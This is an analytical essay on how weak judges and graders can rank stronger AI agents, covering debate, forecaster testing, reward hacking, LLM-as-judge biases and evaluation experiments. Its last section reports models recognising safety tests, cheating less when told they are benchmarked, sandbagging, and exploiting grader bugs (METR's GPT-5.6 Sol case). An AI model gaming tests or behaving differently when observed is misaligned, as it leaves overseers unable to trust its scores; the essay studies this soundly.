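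Optimal play could require debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore examines protocols that limit debaters' time. When such a protocol exists, the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that fits within the limit and gives it the larger expected payoff. But the guarantee depends on that debater finding the strategy. In the example above, a debater that can't tell which midpoint is wrong may lose by leading the judge to a correct step.

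The same guarantee makes debate a poor way to rank debaters who have been given a side. Suppose two optimal debaters argue 100 questions, each defending the correct answer in 50. Each wins those 50, so they tie. If one debater wins 90 instead, at least 40 of its wins must be for wrong answers. The scores then differ only because wrong answers won, and the winner may be better at reasoning or just better at persuading.

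Letting the debaters choose their own answers helps the judge tell them apart, since a more accurate agent will more often be on the correct side. But when both choose the same answer, they have nothing to debate, and the judge can't tell which is more capable.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

A grader can't always check individual answers. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry day shows whether 70% was right. Economists have studied whether a grader with a longer record can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from an ignorant one who is trying to pass the test.

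*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can pass a test that compares its average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day. After that, it forecasts 100% if its forecasts have been too low on average, and 0% if they have been too high. The sum of its forecasts stays within 0.5 of the number of rainy days, so after 100 days the two averages differ by half a percentage point, whatever the weather.

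A stricter test might seem to solve the problem. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and passes an informed forecaster with probability $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the true probabilities are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The proof imagines a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the weather:

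1. Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster picks a theory that assigns a probability to every sequence. The forecaster wins if it passes the test.
2. Suppose Nature picks its sequence at random and the forecaster knows the odds. The forecaster can announce those odds as its theory. This theory is true, so it passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
3. The minimax theorem states that in games of this kind, if both players can randomise, the forecaster can do just as well without knowing Nature's odds.
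4. The forecaster therefore has a way of choosing theories at random that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every possible sequence.

Some tests are easy to beat in this way. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that a forecaster passes if the weather that occurred was more likely under its theory than under a fixed benchmark. Suppose each of ten days is either wet or dry, and the benchmark treats all 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it probability zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. It then fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

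Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no limit on how much data they collect, provided that any rejection depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. In 2008, Shmaya extended it to a very broad class of tests that can use an infinite record. The forecaster has to know the test, but choosing the test at random doesn't protect a tester if the forecaster knows the probability of each test being chosen. If the forecaster doesn't know those probabilities, no single strategy passes every test of this kind.

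One solution is to ask the forecaster for a complete theory in advance, including what they would predict after events that never happen. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that an informed forecaster is likely to pass but an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. An evaluator can do something similar with an AI agent by running copies of it on invented histories.

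Another option is to limit which theories the forecaster may submit. Suppose everyone knows that a coin has one of 100 clearly different biases, and the forecaster must name it. An ignorant forecaster has only a 1% chance of being right, and enough tosses will expose a wrong choice. Pomatto proves that a limited set of theories allows reliable testing exactly when some weighted average of them is far enough from every theory in the set. The tester can then use that average as the benchmark. In the earlier example, the ignorant forecaster could submit any theory, including one designed to beat the benchmark. The drawback of limiting the set is that the tester will reject a correct theory if it isn't on the list.

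### Comparing two forecasters

Ranking two forecasters can be easier than certifying one. *Comparative Testing of Experts*, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, shows that a simple test can identify, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters is informed. The exception, according to Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), is when the ignorant forecaster's predictions end up close to the informed one's.

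To see why, suppose the true chance of rain on some day is 80%, and an ignorant forecaster says $q$. The ratio of its probability for what happens to the true probability is $q/0.8$ if it rains and $(1-q)/0.2$ if it doesn't. On average, this ratio is

$$0.8 \times \frac{q}{0.8} + 0.2 \times \frac{1-q}{0.2} = 1,$$

whatever $q$ is. The product of the daily ratios therefore also averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The ignorant forecaster can't reliably overtake an informed one, even if it knows the test and sees the other's past forecasts.

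An ignorant forecaster may fall behind an informed one quickly. If the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others, and the ignorant forecaster always says 50%, the evidence after 50 days will typically favour the informed forecaster by about 15,000 to 1. The grader needs no knowledge of meteorology, because it can use the informed forecaster's predictions as the standard.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky consider tests that compare two forecasters and either pick one as better informed or return no verdict. If such a test must never rank an uninformed forecaster above one who knows the true probabilities, it must leave some comparisons undecided. For example, if two weather forecasters give probabilities of 60% and 70% on the first day and agree every day after that, the first day's weather is the only evidence of which one is better informed.

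The guarantee also holds only if one forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one is better at forecasting winter days and the other is better at summer days, which one scores higher depends on how many winter and summer days the test includes, just as the order of agents A and B depended on the weights of tests 2 and 3.

### When passing requires hard calculations

Sandroni's proof shows that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing, but not that anyone could calculate it. Fortnow and Vohra show that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test that no forecaster within the limit can pass on every sequence. This doesn't help a weak grader, which may not have time to run the test.

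Their second test runs in time proportional to the length of the record, which is fast enough for a weak grader. It treats the sequence of outcomes as a code for a number followed by a list of other numbers. It fails the forecaster if the list is the correct factorisation of the number and the forecaster's probability for that list, given the number, was below $\varepsilon$. It passes the forecaster in every other case.

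An informed forecaster rarely fails, because outcomes it correctly considers improbable rarely occur. But to be sure of passing on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, anyone could find the factors by drawing random lists from its forecasts, after about 20 attempts on average. Factoring puzzles make good trapdoors because large numbers are hard to factor, so such a forecaster probably can't exist in practice. Another of their tests uses the messages of an interactive proof instead of factors, and an ignorant forecaster that could always pass it could solve every problem in PSPACE.

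Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's result has little relevance to practical forecasters, which seems too strong. They show that no practical strategy is likely to let an ignorant forecaster pass every test, but the forecaster needs to pass only the test it faces. Real weather records don't encode factorisations, so almost everyone would pass their test, and the simple strategy of correcting the average takes hardly any calculation.

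Their test also doesn't separate knowledge from computing power. An agent that could factor large numbers might pass without knowing which sequence Nature will produce. The grader then couldn't distinguish it from an informed forecaster.

### When the score leaves something out

A grader that checks some qualities of agents' work perfectly can still rank the agents in the wrong order if it ignores other qualities. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the evaluator wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work.

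Let $w_i$ be how much the evaluator values quality $i$ and $r_i$ how strongly the score rewards it. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score, as opposed to the evaluator's real aims, drives the agent. The agent then acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the score covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't.}\end{cases}$$

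Wang and Huang prove that the agent generally puts too little effort into the qualities that the score leaves out. Suppose a programmer's score depends on whether the code passes its tests, but the evaluator cares equally about whether it is easy to maintain. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and set $r_i$ and $w_i$ to 1. An agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the two qualities weights of 1 and 0.5, so it spends four times as much effort on passing tests. Here it is next to an agent that has more effort to spend and ignores the score:

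| Agent | Effort on passing tests | Effort on maintainability | Score | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64 | 16 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 100 units, $\lambda = 0$ | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The score ranks the first agent higher, although the second has more resources and does better work overall.

Wang and Huang claim more than their model supports when they present this distortion as unavoidable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work. A single overall mark has only one dimension, but if it rewards every quality in proportion to its value, an agent that maximises the mark does the best possible work. The distortion arises when evaluators leave qualities out or weight them wrongly, which they often do.

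They also argue that every tool an agent can use creates something to check, and that every pair of tools may too, because the agent may combine them badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator with the resources to check five things per tool covers 91% of them when there are 10 tools and 10% when there are 100.

Wang and Huang also consider what happens if evaluation covers less as an agent's capability rises, an assumption they call plausible but not undeniable. They reason that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, which a fixed evaluation captures less well. They conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would benefit from spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that further increases in capability could then make the results worse for the evaluator. They offer only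 a partial analysis for both conjectures.

The assumption doesn't hold for every kind of work. Freivalds's test is equally reliable for all agents, and a more capable agent may be able to supply a proof that makes its answer easier to check. Where the assumption holds, a grader would judge the strongest agents on the smallest share of their work, so its ranking of those agents would be the least reliable.

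### Visible differences, ties and reversals

A weak grader can tell agents apart by how often they give correct answers that it can check and by how well their forecasts match events. It can rank very strong agents this way if it can keep setting harder questions. Agents tie if they answer all of its questions correctly or differ only in qualities it doesn't examine.

The order can be reversed when the grader accepts answers because they sound convincing. Suppose an agent is right with probability $a$, and the grader always accepts right answers. The grader checks a random share $c$ of the answers and rejects any wrong ones it finds. It accepts an unchecked wrong answer with probability $s$, which depends on how persuasive the agent is. The agent's expected score is then

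$$a + (1-a)(1-c)s.$$

An accurate agent might have $a = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$, and a persuasive one $a = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$. If the grader checks nothing, the accurate agent scores 82% and the persuasive one 92%. The accurate agent scores higher once the grader checks more than a third of the answers. If the grader can't check any answers, a longer test will only make it more confident in the wrong order. Real judges' values of $s$ have to come from experiments.

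## What do experiments show about weaker and stronger judges?

More capable models tend to be better judges, but the relationship is loose, and some of their faults don't shrink as they improve. In the Generalized Turing Test, the weaker fixed examiners couldn't sort the other models, while in SKATE weak models could score stronger ones because a program supplied the right answers. Judges usually have no such program and have to pick the better of two answers to an open-ended question. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) fitted the ratings in its oversight games as a function of general capability made of straight segments (piecewise-linear).

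### How much does the ranking depend on the judge?

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) had five judges compare 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

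| Judge | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 67% |

The larger judge did better within each family, but Qwen3 235B was barely ahead of the far smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Even the best judge ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently from people. Some of this disagreement isn't error, because people on Chatbot Arena wrote their own prompts and may value different things in an answer.

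### Do judges grade better what they can answer?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice exams, school mathematics and writing. Each judge answered 100 questions per task, then marked three other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect, for a total of 6,300 verdicts per judge.

Judges that answered more questions correctly also graded better overall. Each judge graded much better on the questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge approved.

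A judge that knew nothing could get nearly the same figures by approving every answer. Its F1 would be 89% on questions where 80% of the answers are right, and 33% where 20% are right. Models often find the same questions hard, so when a judge gets a question wrong itself, most of the answers it grades on that question tend to be wrong too. The judges in the experiment did approve too many answers. Mistral Large 2's approval rate was, on average, 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct.

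Lin and colleagues therefore held the correctness of the graded answer fixed and measured the remaining correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but this seems too strong. All 33 correlations were positive, and high accuracy can limit how large a correlation can be. If a judge answers 98% of questions correctly and grades 90% correctly, the ordinary correlation between the two is at most 0.43, even if it misgrades every question it fails to answer correctly.

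Showing the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. The method helps only if the judge's answers are good. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found that it improved grading once a judge could answer more than half the questions itself. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will reject an agent that answers correctly and may approve one that makes the same mistake.

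### How often do verdicts contradict one another?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that judges' preferences can also be non-transitive, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranking can therefore change with the model that the others are compared against. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on training judges to be more consistent, notes that the problem affects even GPT-4 and that trying six wordings of the judge's instructions helped little.

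In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the violations for 13 judges. They collected two sets of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question in each set. Every judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts per judge for each set. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

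They recorded how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. They also calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change, at minimum, to produce a weak order. The last column below shows how many of those changes are needed because of the swapped verdicts alone.

| Judge | Pairs affected by swapping, easy set | Pairs affected by swapping, hard set | Changes needed, hard set | Changes due to swapping, at least |
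|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

If a judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, at least one must change to fit any ranking. Gemini's verdicts disagree on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 changes per question and leaves only 0.33 for other contradictions. Most of the count therefore reflects sensitivity to presentation order rather than cyclic preferences. The 0.33 may understate the cycles, though, because each inconsistent pair can be settled in whichever direction suits the ranking.

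Feng and colleagues write that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but they report a figure of 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different people saw the two orders, so the human figures include disagreements between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

Judges became somewhat more consistent when they wrote criteria for a question once and applied them to every pair, which reduced the effect of swapping by 16%. A panel of three strong judges barely helped. Its rate on the hard set was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for its best member. When copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debated before deciding, the rate rose from 38.6% to 65.1%.

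The less consistent judges also made more mistakes on 599 questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and transitive.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such measures make judges look worse than they are, because most inconsistency occurs on closely matched pairs, where it does little harm to ranking accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the worse of two texts should win 45% of the time if they are 0.2 apart in log-odds, but only 5% of the time if they are 3 apart. A wrong verdict on the second pair is therefore much stronger evidence that the judge is poor.

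They tested six small judges on two sets of 200 texts written by people, so that the ranking to recover didn't depend on any model. One set contained school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained graded student essays. Here are the results for four judges on the reading passages, where the closest and farthest quarters are the pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the teachers' ratings:

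| Judge | Same verdict after swapping, all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on most pairs when the two texts were swapped, yet its ranking was about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. Two conflicting verdicts on a pair cancel out and count as a tie. GPT-5.4-nano was far more consistent, but it probably made more systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out.

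None of the judges produced a measurable share of strict cycles in either set. In nearly all the violations of transitivity, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A ranked above C. These are the false ties that Luce's semiorders describe, so they are compatible with a single scale.

Across both sets, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest quarter of pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. With only 12 data points from six judges, 0.56 is too uncertain to show that overall consistency is a poor guide to ranking accuracy. Feng and colleagues found a stronger link, but they compared inconsistency with mistakes on individual pairs, many of which may hardly affect a ranking.

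The argument is most reassuring for rankings that include both strong and weak agents. Brocai and Becker accept that pairs of closely matched agents will matter more as judges improve and when leaderboards compare similar leading models.

### Weighting judges by their discrimination

An evaluator with several judges can weight their verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

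$$\Pr(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score. A judge with a high $\gamma_k$ nearly always prefers the better agent, and one with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random. The method estimates the agents' scores and the judges' discriminations together, without an answer key.

Suppose a stronger judge and a weaker judge each compare agents A and B 1,000 times, but only the weaker judge compares agent C with B.

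| Comparison | Sharp judge | Blunt judge |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 88% | 62% |
| C preferred to B | – | 73% |

Pooling the verdicts puts A and C in the wrong order. A beats B 75% of the time and C beats B 73% of the time, so A ranks slightly above C. But the log-odds for A over B are 2 for the sharp judge and 0.5 for the blunt one. If we set the gap between A and B to 1, the judges' discriminations are also 2 and 0.5. The blunt judge's log-odds of 1 for C over B then correspond to a gap of 2, so C is twice as far above B as A is.

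The reversal arises because the judges saw different pairs, so more verdicts in the same proportions wouldn't correct it. If the model is right and every judge compares every pair equally often, pooling the verdicts gives the right order with enough verdicts, but it distorts the gaps and wastes data.

In a pool of eight judges, Xu and colleagues estimated discriminations from 0.046 for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two agents' scores differ by 1, the first judge would prefer the better agent 51% of the time and the second would do so 97% of the time. Size was a poor predictor of discrimination, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 1.419.

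Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92 in this pool. However, the reference came from applying the same weighted model to the full data, so the test favoured weighting. A more independent test used human votes on 20 older models from Chatbot Arena. With ten judges, weighting raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's score of 0.728 was almost the same as Claude-v1's 0.725, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

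The method can't show whether a single scale exists, because it assumes one. With every $\gamma_k$ positive, all judges must prefer the same agent in each pair, and they differ only in how reliably they do so. If one judge values accuracy and another values style, two agents may be incomparable, but the model will still rank them on a single scale. A judge's discrimination measures how sharply its verdicts follow the ranking inferred from all the judges' verdicts, not whether they are correct.

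### Choosing a reference model

The number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added, so leaderboards often compare each agent only with one reference model, or anchor. For 22 agents, this takes 21 comparisons per prompt instead of 231. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor and found that those of middling strength gave the most accurate rankings.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor. The ranking made with it had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs, so about 5 of the 231 pairs were in a different order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the group, with a tau of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in a different order.

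An anchor separates agents best when it is close to their level, and a very strong one separates them poorly because it beats nearly all of them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts didn't separate them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time.

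For any two models, a prompt is informative if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. To detect that one model does better on 55% of informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them. This requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

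Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. Replacing the best anchor with the worst lowered the tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while replacing the best judge with the worst lowered it by 0.18. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors are usually further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

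Whether an anchor is middling depends on which models are being compared. An anchor that suits a broad leaderboard may be too weak to separate the leading models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend checking an anchor on a small sample first, and comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, since this takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor.

### Comparing two correct solutions

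A benchmark is saturated when several models score close to 100%, so its scores no longer rank them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a judge can still tell models apart by how they reach the right answer. The judge reads two models' transcripts for the same question, including their reasoning, messages and tool use. Both solutions are correct, and the judge has to say which model is more capable.

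The researchers simulated saturation with past models. For each six-month period, they kept questions that the three strongest models of the previous period had all answered correctly, and took up to 100 of them in each of four fields. They used comparisons among seven or eight earlier models of known ability to estimate how the judge's preferences related to gaps in ability. They then used comparisons with a new model to predict the new model's ability on harder questions that the judge never saw.

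For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, which corresponds to a typical error of about half a unit of ability. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an average squared error of 1.01. Assigning every new model the average ability of the earlier ones gave 1.37, but this is a weak baseline because it ignores progress. In coding, the early-2026 models averaged about one unit above those from late 2025, so a forecast that extended the recent trend might have removed much of the baseline's error.

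The judge's predictions didn't get worse for models much stronger than the strongest earlier model. They also beat the baseline for six closed models whose reasoning was hidden, and changing the judge made little difference. This suggests a judge can rank models on work it might not be able to do itself, but the advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

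The method failed badly when models changed how they worked, so a scale calibrated on one generation of models may not hold for the next. In mathematics, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the reasoning models' error only to 3.37, so the extra text alone doesn't explain it.

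### Do judges favour themselves?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is biased, and a simple average can't distinguish the two. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares how the judge and outside judges rank the same answer. Self-preference remained after the researchers allowed for the order of presentation and for how generous each judge was. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names is a poor safeguard.

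Stronger judges aren't necessarily less biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while older and weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families.

These biases were small, but so are the gaps between leading models. The bias was about as large as a 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Suppose two models should score 0.90 and 0.89, and each adds 0.02 to its own score when it is the judge. The first judge gives 0.92 and 0.89, and the second gives 0.90 and 0.91. Each ranks itself first, so the two models are incomparable if $G$ contains both judges. Averaging the judges' scores restores the right order here because their biases are equal, but unequal biases could still reverse it.

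Some evaluations find little self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own family, and its model comparisons stayed stable whichever judge was used. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little bias when models graded short answers taken from a given text. But it counted a case as bias only if a judge accepted its own answer and all the other judges rejected it, which would miss any bias that related judges share.

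### Errors that related models share

A panel that bars models from judging their own answers can still include judges from the same model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines family preference in such panels and cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Models with similar training may also share misconceptions, in which case a judge will accept a related model's mistake because it would have made the same one.

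Suppose two agents each answer 80% of questions correctly, and one of them is related to the judge. The judge accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 70% of the related agent's wrong answers and 30% of the other agent's. The related agent scores 94% and the other 86%. If both agents improve to 95% accuracy and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2. Real differences between agents may shrink just as much, so the bias can still decide which agent ranks first. A stronger judge would help only if it accepted fewer of its relatives' wrong answers.

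Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of them come from the same family and always agree, their verdict is always the majority verdict, which is then right 80% of the time.

Weighting judges by discrimination could make this worse. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the agents' scores and the judges' discriminations. A large group of related judges with the same bias would shift the estimated ranking towards that bias, and each would seem highly discriminating because it agrees closely with that ranking. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work and recommend panels drawn from several model families.

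## What does a score mean when the agent knows it is being tested?

Even an unbiased judge can grade only the work an agent hands in. An agent that recognises a test may hold back, which makes its score too low, or exploit a flaw in the test, which makes its score too high. Agents would keep the same ranking if they all did this to the same extent, but the evidence so far suggests that they differ widely.

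### Two lower bounds don't make a ranking

Suppose agent A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and agent B answers 60, and either may have failed some on purpose. Ignoring lucky guesses, A can answer at least 70 and B at least 60. If B deliberately failed 20 questions it could have answered and A did this with none, B is more capable, able to answer 80 questions to A's 70. If A deliberately failed 10 and B none, A is more capable, able to answer 80 to B's 60. The test scores are the same in both cases, and a longer test won't distinguish the cases if each agent keeps withholding the same share of its correct answers.

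To rank the two, the evaluator also needs an upper limit on what each agent can do. Suppose no agent hides more than $d$ points. With $d = 5$, B can answer at most 65 questions, so A ranks above it. With $d = 15$, B might reach 75, so the order is undetermined. The result is a semiorder, like the one that small measurement errors produce, but adding questions reduces measurement error without reducing $d$.

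Cheating adds uncertainty in the other direction. If it can add up to $e$ points to a score, an agent's capability lies somewhere between $e$ points below its score and $d$ points above. The evaluator can be sure that A is more capable than B only if

$$s_A - s_B > d + e,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. If both limits are 5 points, A's lead of 10 is just too small.

### How often do models recognise tests?

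OpenAI compared how six of its models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, its programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They therefore sometimes suspect a test when there is none. These figures don't count cases where a model recognised a test without writing it down.

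All six models did worse on the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching. The test measured whether models respect warnings, and some of them misread its purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they inferred the right purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the runs that misled the models may have been harder anyway. The researchers also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

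For a ranking, the spread between 10.2 and 37.4 points matters more than the average. Two models that both succeed 80% of the time in real use could score 69.8% and 42.6% on this test, even though neither is sandbagging in the sense of trying to fail.

Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which count what models write. They come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, as reported in a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the card for giving little or no estimate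 of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't work out $d$ or $e$. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test recognition in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that did measure an effect. Peralice placed two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

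The same post shows how a model's ability to recognize a test could mislead someone comparing two models. Across a benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had unintended flaws, and the author's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders to a similar extent. Fable 5.2's lower rate on the benchmark may mean that it is more honest than Opus 5.5, or only that it is better at spotting a trap.

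### Three time horizons for one model

The clearest case of a score failing to reflect capability is an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. It measured the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

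METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. METR calculated the horizon three times, counting the cheating attempts differently each time.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
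| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. An example shows why each rule can go wrong. Suppose agent B could honestly solve 65 of 100 tasks. It cheats on 40 of the 100, including 20 it could have solved honestly, and solves 45 of the other 60.

| Cheating attempts count as | B's score |
|---|---|
| Failures | 45% |
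| Missing data | 75% |
| Successes | 85% |

None of these scores is the right answer, 65%. Counting cheating as failure assumes that B couldn't have solved any of the tasks it cheats on, and counting it as success assumes that B could have solved them all. Leaving those tasks out assumes that they are no harder than the rest. An agent that solves 60 tasks and never cheats would rank above B under the first rule and below it under the other two.

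In Sol's case, leaving out the attempts also meant losing all the data on several informative long tasks. The suite has few long tasks. The current version, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed some existing tasks, in some cases because they were easy to exploit.

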